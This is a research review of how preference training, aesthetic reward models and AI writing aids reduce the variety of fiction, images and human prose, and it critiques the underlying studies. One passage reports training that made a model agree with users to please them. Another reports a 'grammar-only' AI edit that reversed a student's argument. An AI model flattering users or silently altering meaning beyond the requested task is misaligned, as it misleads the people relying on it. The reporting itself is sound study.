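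On GSM8K, the average distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 percent of the loss was therefore a narrowing among right answers, and the rest came from the removal of wrong ones. (The researchers' summary gives 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, somewhat lower than their detailed figures imply.)

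The share of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to narrowing among correct answers varied widely between tasks. It was less than 10 percent on HumanEval, a coding test, and 83 percent on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows instructions about matters such as format. Of the six tasks, IFEval is probably the closest to writing, because many different texts can satisfy the same instruction.

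Dividing the loss this way for fiction requires deciding which stories count as good. A researcher could keep only the stories that score above some threshold, but the result would depend on who set it. Suppose training eliminates melodrama. Writers who prefer restraint would count most of the lost melodramas as failures and see the change as an improvement, while readers who enjoy melodrama would see it as a loss of good stories. Researchers could at least repeat the calculation with each group's threshold and report how much the result changes.

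### Training a writer and a judge

If post-training made models prefer predictable stories as well as write them, models used as judges would reward the loss of variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of such a preference, and they also show at which stage of training the writing changed. They studied two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. In each family, the model at each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers then used the other family's base model to calculate how unpredictable the tokens in the stories were on average.

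Almost all of the change came from SFT. Measured by this outside reader, OLMo-2's stories after SFT were 9.2 percent less surprising than those of its base model, and Zephyr's were 24.9 percent less surprising. DPO reversed a little of this, bringing the figures to 7.0 and 24.0 percent. If a typicality bias in the preference data were the main cause, DPO should have made the stories even more predictable. However, the DPO stories were less surprising than the SFT ones when measured by each family's own finished model, so DPO may have strengthened habits that the outside reader's scores did not capture. Two stories can also both be easy to predict and have different plots, so predictability does not directly measure sameness.

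The finding about the judges is less firm. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out that the judges' preference for the more predictable story grew by about five percentage points when the two stories differed greatly in predictability. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so the researchers could not fully separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for the writing of a particular stage.

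Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. When asked which text was "more creative", OLMo-2's base model chose the real story 95 percent of the time. After SFT it did so 47 percent of the time, mostly because it answered "A" whichever text came first. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". When asked which text was "better", every model chose the real story at least 88 percent of the time. Larger judges may not fail this check, but it is easy to run, and a creativity score from a judge that fails it is weak evidence of creativity.

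The researchers also tried to get stories from Zephyr that were less predictable but equally good. Asking for an improbable story did not make the results less predictable. Sampling at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance, made the stories less predictable but also produced some that contradicted themselves. In one, a map shows a river that turns out not to have existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was less predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones.

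The sample is tiny and the model is small, but the result suggests one way that quality and variety can conflict. If a model's unusual stories are often broken, a reward that penalizes broken stories will also remove many of the unusual ones. A stronger model that could write unusual stories without breaking them would lose less variety.

### Whose preferences the models learned

These studies trace when variety disappears, but they do not test the effect of a profession's taste. Kirk and colleagues used preference data from hired annotators, who chose summaries using a list of criteria. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, and its preference pairs came largely from other models.

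*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the 260,000 pairs in OLMo 3's DPO data. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. In nearly half the pairs, then, an answer was preferred only because the larger model wrote it, so any literary taste in those pairs comes from differences between how the two Qwen models write.

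The same paper describes an experiment that researchers could adapt to fiction. The researchers started with one SFT version of OLMo 3 and ran DPO on only the Qwen pairs or only the GPT-judged pairs. The Qwen pairs made the model more likely to agree with users to please them. Because the starting model and method were the same, the data probably caused the difference. For fiction, researchers could train one copy of a model on MFA writers' choices and another on general readers' choices, then count how many kinds of story each writes.

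## Image generators tuned to an aesthetic score

Developers were training image generators on a score for beauty about two years before researchers built a reward model from MFA writers' edits. An image generator typically starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it produces a picture that fits the user's description. Developers first used one popular score to help choose the pictures such models learned from, and researchers later used it as a reward.

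### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The score comes from LAION, a non-profit that gathered 5.86 billion captioned images from the web into a collection called LAION-5B. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built a model to pick out the better-looking images by predicting how much people would say they like each one, from 1 to 10.

OpenAI's CLIP first turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with the embeddings it makes for texts. The predictor multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Schuhmann reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) that some more complex models predicted the ratings slightly better, but that the simple model's rankings looked best to him.

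In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's history through code, documentation and an unlisted video. The ratings came from three collections.

| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 210 |
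| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The contest site's ratings are the closest thing here to a profession's standards, because English-speaking photographers judged one another's work there. They rated each photograph against others on the same theme, such as skyscapes, but the predictor was trained without the themes. The AVA paper reported that photographs on unhappy themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores, and that photographs that divided the voters were often unconventional. Training on average scores hides such divisions, because a photograph that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the voters rate 2 and half rate 8.

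The AI enthusiasts in SAC rated computer-generated images, and the 50 most active gave 87.4 percent of the ratings. According to SAC's documentation, their taste leans toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric" images. Most images in SAC and LAION-Logos had only one rating. Schuhmann included each collection once in the training data, so one enthusiast's opinion of an image apparently counted as much as the average of about 210 photographers' votes.

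### From filter to reward

Schuhmann ran the predictor on the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions. About 600 million, or a quarter, scored at least 5. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an influential open generator, trained its first version on those images. Only 625,000 of the 2.37 billion, about one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use these to fine-tune generators.

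In the formula for the optimum, a filter changes the starting probabilities π₀ rather than the reward. If a kind of picture is rare after filtering, a later reward that neither favors nor penalizes it will leave it rare. Developers now disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to say how many current generators depend on the predictor. NVIDIA still included it in version 26.04 of its software for curating training data.

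Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used the score as a reward in an early reinforcement learning experiment. The training shifted the model's output from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and its original figures are unreliable. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, report that the aesthetic reward had a bug and use corrected results from Black's team instead.

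Later researchers have mostly trained generators on reward models such as PickScore and HPS, which learn from people's choices between images, though some still use aesthetic predictors. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on a newer aesthetic predictor and scored each picture alongside a slightly noisier copy to offset the predictor's overall bias.

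### Which pictures score well

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs. The small share of photographs makes the drawings in Black and colleagues' experiment less surprising. No image from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5. The researchers conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that its scores reflect white, Western taste.

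The museum's figures do not distinguish a bias against certain cultures from a bias against photographs of objects. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, 4.29, and none of its 30,011 images reached 6.5. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues accept that the predictor's preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern. A fairer test would compare works in one medium, such as Persian manuscript paintings and European watercolors.

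The researchers scored 81,444 mostly Western works from WikiArt, an online collection in which the differences in medium matter less. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39 percent of the collection but 73 percent of the works that scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Only one of 762 works by Picasso reached 6.5, compared with 208 of 214 by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes.

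Cortès and a similar painter, Antoine Blanchard, account for 376 of the high scores. If all their pictures count as cityscapes, only about 4 percent of other artists' cityscapes reached 6.5, which is close to the rate for landscapes. The high scores for cityscapes may therefore mostly reflect these two painters' style. There is much stronger evidence that realistic pictures score higher than abstract ones.

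Taylor and colleagues also compared captions in LAION's own collection. Captions of images that scored at least 6.5 mentioned women more often than captions of lower-scoring images, and mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims less often. Among the captions of the higher-scoring images, 15,706 mentioned women, 102 used the word "gay" or "gays", and none used "non-binary". The researchers see this as the "male gaze" of Western art history. But captions are an incomplete record of who is pictured, since they rarely mention that someone is white. Only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings from WikiArt reached 6.5, so the score does not simply reward pictures of undressed women.

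Most of these comparisons use a cutoff of 6.5, while the first Stable Diffusion used 5. Most works by Picasso (median score 5.51) and Salvador Dalí (5.17) would have passed the lower cutoff, but more than half of the museum's images of Islamic art, and of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, would have failed it.

### Reward models and unconventional pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether newer reward models reward an unattractive picture when the user asked for one. They had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Several generators then made a picture from each version. A reward model passed if it gave the higher score to the picture that better fit the unusual request. A large vision-language model judged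 which picture fit better, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters.

CLIP and BLIP only measure how well a picture matches a text. CLIP was right 91 percent of the time and BLIP 97 percent. Among the reward models, PickScore was right 85 percent of the time, HPSv2.1 57 percent and HPSv3 only 38 percent, which is worse than guessing. Several of these models are built on CLIP or BLIP, so their failures probably come from preference training rather than an inability to match pictures to text. Guo and colleagues call the reward models' performance very poor, but that is too harsh for PickScore, which did as well as GPT-5.

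HPSv3 is also directly linked to a professional standard. Its developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80 percent of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95 percent. This filtering removes most cases in which people's tastes differ, which may help explain the low score, although Guo and colleagues did not test that directly.

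Another test paired 2,928 AVA photographs that had deliberate effects, such as blur, film damage or extreme exposure, with clean AI-generated pictures of the same subjects. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. A generator trained hard on this reward would learn to ignore such requests.

### Variety before and after tuning

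*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative comparison. The researchers trained copies of FLUX.1 Dev, an open image generator, on HPS-v2.1 using four methods. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO adapt the GRPO algorithm to images, SRPO is from Shen and colleagues, and D²-Align is Chen and colleagues' own remedy.

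Each copy generated images from 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The prompts described the desired variety explicitly, for example an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, or a fire hydrant in the Rococo style. Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between the faces' embeddings. Style coverage estimates how much of the range of real WikiArt paintings the generated pictures match. The other two measures track differences in where objects appear and differences in brightness, contrast and saturation.

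| Model | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | HPS-v2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

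Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, including three quarters of its style coverage. The true loss could be larger, because Guo and colleagues think FLUX.1 Dev had probably already gone through some aesthetic tuning.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the training with a second reward, the CLIP score for how well a picture matches its prompt. With Flow-GRPO, style coverage was then 0.133 instead of 0.044, and tonal variety 0.316 instead of 0.168. The starting model and method were the same, so the choice of reward affected variety. But the HPS score also rose less, to 0.343, so part of the improvement may come from weaker optimization of the aesthetic reward.

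D²-Align tries to correct the reward. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the scores of glossy pictures that people disliked. They learn a small shift in the prompt's embedding instead of choosing words by hand. The corrected embedding is 1.5 times the embedding shifted one way, minus 0.5 times the embedding shifted the opposite way. They choose the shift that gives the untuned generator's pictures the highest corrected score, so the generator probably has less to gain by moving away from those pictures. They then hold the shift fixed and train the generator.

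The table alone does not show that this correction preserved the variety, because lighter training could explain some of the result. Chen and colleagues trained D²-Align and SRPO for 20 steps but DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300, although these numbers are hard to compare because a step does different things in different methods. They also report that adding the learned shift to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, reduced the loss of variety, which is better evidence for the correction.

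In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty would be enough to preserve variety. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with GRPO cut its Vendi score, the effective number of different pictures, from 79 to 37. Adding the penalty raised it only to 44. Their own method, DRIFT, gives a bonus to pictures that differ from others made for the same prompt, and changes how training samples both pictures and prompts. It reached 45 while earning a much higher reward than GRPO with or without the penalty. DRIFT recovered about half of the lost variety as measured by DreamSim, but only about a fifth by Vendi score. The DreamSim figure may overstate the improvement because DRIFT's bonus uses that measure.

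Engineers may also miss the loss of variety during training. With language models, they often track entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equivalent measure can't detect this loss in flow models, such as FLUX. At each step, the model predicts the next version of the picture and the training procedure adds noise of a preset size. Entropy depends only on the noise size and the number of dimensions, so it stays constant even if every prediction leads to nearly the same face. Tan and colleagues instead measure how spread out the pictures are in an embedding space, and report a better balance of quality and variety when training rewards that spread.

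### Loops with no aesthetic reward

Pictures can also become generic without any reward training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture from a prompt and LLaVA, a model that describes images, caption it. The caption became the next prompt, and the loop ran for 100 rounds. They started from 100 varied prompts at each of seven levels of randomness, for 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final captions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

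A loop like this compounds small losses. If each round kept a given detail 95 percent of the time, the detail would have about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds. The models replace lost details with things common in their training data. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, Hintze attributes much of the drift to what people tend to photograph. A person who asks for one picture goes through a single round, so the result applies more to automated chains of models than to ordinary use.

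The figure of 12 is also less striking than it sounds, because the researchers chose the number of groups with a standard statistical rule that would produce some number for any collection of captions. Some of the groups are as broad as "natural landscapes and animals". The researchers also prompted LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" and in at most 50 words, which may have made the captions more dramatic and left out unusual details.

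When Hintze and colleagues combined four generators with four caption models, the caption model explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the text changed between rounds. The generator explained only 0.2 percent, although one of the four had been through aesthetic tuning. Aesthetic tuning is therefore probably not necessary for the drift. The analysis measured the amount of change rather than its direction, so it does not show that the generators ended up with the same motifs. Aesthetic selection also entered the loops through another generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 1, whose developers had used LAION's filter. Running the loop with one generator before and after reward tuning would show what the tuning adds.

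### Asking for a different style

Defenders of aesthetic tuning argue that most people prefer the tuned pictures, and that anyone who wants something else can ask for it. Chen and colleagues had 20 people choose among the five models' pictures for 100 ordinary prompts. They chose D²-Align's picture 48.2 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. This supports the view that people like some tuned pictures, but D²-Align was the model that had kept its variety, so the result does not show that people must accept less variety to get pictures they like.

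Heavily tuned models often failed to produce something different when asked. In a second study, Chen and colleagues asked people which model best delivered the variety the prompts requested. For tone, people chose untuned FLUX 26.7 percent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with a version of FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture it made for an unconventional request fit that request no better than the picture it made for the ordinary caption.

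The same model had trouble generating unhappy faces. Guo and colleagues used BLIP to score how well each face showed the requested emotion. The tuned model scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, while FLUX.1 Dev scored about 0.5 for both. An artist who asked this model for an angry portrait would often get a calm or cheerful one.

Other tuned models did better. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium followed unconventional requests about as often after training on PickScore as before, although its pictures became more polished. FLUX Krea, whose developers tuned it to their own team's taste rather than a general standard, followed such requests best among the FLUX models. Guo and colleagues suggest this may be because it started from an untuned model and had only light training, or because tuning to something other than a general standard preserved some flexibility. Their comparison can't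 separate the two explanations, so it doesn't show whether one team's taste is a safer target than an average of everyone's. Google's Nano Banana scored 0.84 for anger and followed unconventional requests best overall. A popular commercial generator can therefore make polished pictures and still respond when users want something different, but a user who asks only for "a portrait" still gets the default.

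## What happens to people's writing and to cultural difference

Because people can edit or reject what a model offers, researchers have also measured the variety of the work that people produce with one.

### Stories written with AI ideas

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were also more alike.

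The model supplied only ideas and the participants wrote the stories, so people's work can become more alike even if they don't copy a model's sentences. A writer who sees only one of the stories may never notice the similarity.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, each comparing people using generative AI with people working without it. A shorter paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, so AI-assisted work scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on similarity. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted score would be higher than a randomly chosen unassisted score about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

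Some studies supplied several of the 61 effect sizes, so the researchers used a three-level analysis, which accounts for this overlap. The effect remained when they varied their methods. They found that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, did not explain it. Tests for publication bias are weak with only 19 studies, though, so the true effect could still be somewhat smaller.

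The effect also depends on the task. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. The analysis found no clear differences among the other three kinds of task: writing, visual art and very open exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. The average of 0.334 may therefore overstate the effect on fiction.

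De Rooij and Biskjaer compare their result to fixation, the finding that people who see an example have trouble thinking of anything unlike it. If fixation is the cause, a thousand people who saw the same example from a human novelist would converge too. In a good control group, each participant would see a different human-written example. Giving each participant a different chatbot might not help as much. Dolan also describes a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people and found that the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's.

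Published essays and artworks became slightly less varied after AI tools spread, and people's ideas seemed to stay more alike even after they stopped using the tools. Both results are tentative because only a few of the studies looked beyond the laboratory or at what people did afterwards. De Rooij and Biskjaer also stress that they did not find that AI makes individuals less creative.

### Rewriting texts that people wrote

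Style can converge even when writers supply all the ideas. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues report, as their main figure, a fall of 21 to 50 percent in the variance of writing complexity in an experiment on 2,000 texts. Most of the more than 880,000 texts they studied belong to a separate analysis of trends. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version of the paper in August 2026.

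The researchers took 1,000 research abstracts and 1,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts, all written before ChatGPT existed. They had three models rewrite every text and gave each version a complexity score based on several features of its language. The table shows how much the variance of those scores changed under two of the instructions.

| Model | Instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
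|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Correct syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Correct syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve results, and ten of those decreases are statistically significant. The published range leaves out one significant decrease, of 18 percent, and the only increase. The paper's two statistical tests give different results on whether that increase is reliable. Variance also exaggerates the change because it squares each text's distance from the average. Decreases of 21 and 50 percent in variance are equivalent to decreases of about 11 and 29 percent in standard deviation.

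This is good evidence that these models narrow style when a writer accepts all their changes. Most people probably accept fewer. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better at correcting grammar without changing anything else.

In a related experiment, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess an author's traits from unedited texts, then tested them on rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for all six groups of traits. For age group, the F1 score dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers' wrong guesses tended toward older, male and Democratic authors.

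That could mean the model pushes everyone toward the style of one social group. But the classifiers were trained only on unedited writing, so they may misclassify polished prose as the work of an older person. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts would show how much information about the writers the rewriting removed.

### Trends since ChatGPT

The larger analysis covers stories from r/WritingPrompts and research abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024. It also covers local news articles from the website Patch up to November 2023. For each month, Sourati and colleagues calculated the variance in the texts' complexity and used a detector to estimate the share written by AI.

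They tested whether variance dropped at once when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and whether it declined faster from then on. They also tested whether the share of AI texts in earlier months helped predict variance in later months, beyond what past variance already predicted. The table shows which results were statistically significant.

| Collection | Texts | Immediate drop | Faster decline afterwards | AI share predicts variance |
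|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 80,238 | No | Yes | Yes, with lags of up to 5 months |
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | No | Yes | Yes, with lags of up to 20 months |
| Local news | 379,583 | Yes | Yes, barely | No |

The faster decline in variety appears in all three collections and is the most convincing result. Research abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, and the estimated rate of decline nearly tripled after its release.

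The other results are harder to interpret. An immediate drop in local news would require many reporters to start using ChatGPT within weeks, so a change at Patch itself seems at least as likely. The Reddit result depends on 20 months of earlier data for both variance and AI use, so the test had to estimate about 40 coefficients from roughly 60 months of data, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns.

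Sourati and colleagues nevertheless describe an immediate shock as part of the general pattern. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, repeats this and adds that AI use reduced the complexity of language. The study measured how much complexity varies between texts, which can decrease even as the average text becomes more complex.

Even the faster decline doesn't show that people have changed how they write. If some of the stories on Reddit now come entirely from a model, the collection would become more uniform even if everyone else wrote as before. Sourati and colleagues suggest that people may also pick up the style of the AI prose they read. Removing the texts the detector flagged and recalculating the variance would help separate these explanations. If people were imitating AI, much of the decline should remain.

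### Pizza, Christmas and Diwali

We can't tell from a fall in variance alone whose style people are moving toward. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment on this question with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

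The researchers randomly assigned participants to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever someone in the AI group paused for a tenth of a second, the tool requested a suggestion of up to ten words, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab. The most common suggestions included "is pizza because" and "is sushi because" for food, and "is christmas because" for festivals.

AI text made up 53 percent of the average Indian participant's essay and 42 percent of the average American's. To measure how alike the essays were, Agarwal and colleagues turned each one into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between essays on the same topic. They compared essays within each country to see whether its writers were converging, and compared Indian essays with American ones to see whether writing in the two countries was becoming more alike.

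Greater similarity between the countries could mean that the Indian writers changed how they wrote, the Americans did, or both. To tell which, one has to compare the Indian essays with American essays written without AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI suggestions made writers within each country more alike and led Indian participants to write more like Americans.

They also read the essays for cultural references. With suggestions, Indian participants described even their own food and festivals in a more Western way and with less cultural detail. Essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, became generic and bland, according to 刘 (2026), in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, a Chinese newspaper article about a *Nature* feature on AI and culture. An essay that mentions lights, sweets and time with family but leaves out prayers to the goddess Lakshmi could almost be about Christmas. A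 count of how many people chose Diwali would not show this change.

Some of the statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The essays by the 24 Indian participants who wrote without AI form 1,104 pairs. When the researchers compared similarity within the two countries, they treated each pair as a separate observation, even though every essay appears in 23 pairs. Shuffling whole participants between groups would give a more reliable test.

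A similar problem affects the finding that Indian participants had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5 percent of tasks compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. The researchers tested the gap on 100 random resamples, and more resamples would make any gap look more significant. With only 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, a difference of four points could easily be chance. The two groups also saved similar shares of their time, 35 and 30 percent. Americans did better only in the speed gained per accepted suggestion.

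In a preliminary check, GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once the text contained some Indian context. But a person who has typed only "My favorite food is" hasn't given it any context, so the tool offers its default just as the writer is choosing a subject. A chatbot that first asked where the writer lived might have a much smaller effect.

### Edits that change the argument

Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting mostly preserved content, with 87 percent of their similarity scores above 0.95. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached a different conclusion using 86 essays about self-driving cars. Students had written the essays in 2021 and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare each model's revision with the student's.

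The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in much the same direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason.

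That example may help explain why the two studies' findings differ. The two versions share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding model could easily score them as very similar. A score above 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that an edit has kept the writer's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings, but their comparison with the students' revisions shows how much an essay would have changed without AI.

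In a separate trial, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 percent more common with heavy chatbot use. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essays were less creative and didn't sound like them, so some people notice the loss and accept it anyway.

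AI editing may also affect the standards by which a profession judges work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, about a fifth of which were AI-generated. These reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and their scores averaged a point higher. These differences could instead reflect which reviewers use AI or which papers they review. But if AI causes them, researchers who want to publish will have a reason to write papers that AI models rate highly.

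### Why culture may keep its variety

The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi points out in the *Nature* feature, as 刘 reports, that globalization has reduced some large-scale kinds of variety, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. His point is a good reason not to project a few years of data into the distant future.

It also fits some of the evidence for homogenization, because differences between countries can shrink while differences within them grow. In the India–US experiment, however, writing became more alike even within each country. Essays of about 50 words are a poor test of whether subcultures will form, but these show no sign of new variety to offset the loss. Even if new subcultures do form, they don't replace a lost language.

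An essay in Quillette (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. When a song or a program is expensive to make, it needs a large audience, so many people share the same few works. The essay argues that if AI makes creation free, a work needs to please only one person, so common culture breaks up into niches and the danger is too little shared culture rather than too much.

The argument is plausible for subject matter. Someone could have a model write a detective novel set in their own village, which no publisher would pay for. But a thousand such novels could have different settings and the same plot, so it matters how much a model's style and structure change with the request. The similarity might also be harder to notice if audiences are fragmented, since nobody would read more than a few of the books.

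People may also react against AI prose. 刘 describes a growing number of writers who avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, partly because they fear readers will think a machine wrote their work. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) studies this avoidance as an "oppositional pathway" of language change.

Such avoidance makes human writing less like AI writing, but not necessarily more varied. If everyone drops the same twenty words, human vocabulary gets smaller. As with the clichés in LAMP, variety increases only if the replacements differ. Avoidance also works best against habits that people can name, such as using "delve". A novelist may not realize that her plot is the one a model would have suggested.

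The effect on variety also depends on how people use a model. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to compare people who use AI to complement their own work with people who use it as a substitute. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) similarly distinguishes deferring to a model's output from questioning and recombining it.

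In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 12 of the 55 people with access to the chatbot refused to let it generate their essay, and about half of the group used little or no generated text. Participants in the India–US experiment ignored nearly nine in ten suggestions, but the ones they accepted supplied about half of each Indian participant's text.

Partial reliance on AI should reduce variety without eliminating it. In the mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026), each writer's style settles between their own preference and the AI's. Suppose two novelists would naturally use melodrama in 10 and 50 percent of their scenes, and each takes half of their style from an AI that uses it in 20 percent. They end up at 15 and 35 percent, so the gap between them halves.

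Sourati and colleagues expect variety to keep falling as AI companies train new models on AI-influenced text. In Thejaswi and colleagues' mathematical model, however, retraining the AI on the two novelists' work would move the novelists to 20 and 40 percent and leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap would narrow further only if the novelists came to rely on the AI more. Thejaswi and colleagues did not test this on real writers.

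### Separating the reward from everything else

Most of these experiments compare people who have a finished assistant with people who have none, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of the training data, SFT, the reward, the interface and everyone using the same model. Sourati and colleagues partly blame the preferences of "a limited set of annotators", but they did not test this. In a 2025 review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, some of the same researchers (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani) also point to training data that overrepresents dominant cultures, and to next-word prediction, which favors common phrases.

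The suggestion of pizza could easily have come from the training data. Much of the English text on the web is American, so a base model might complete "My favorite food is" in the same way. GPT-4o's base model isn't public, but researchers could check this by comparing the base and finished versions of an open model such as OLMo 3. If both favored pizza equally, the reward would not have caused the bias, though it would have failed to correct it.

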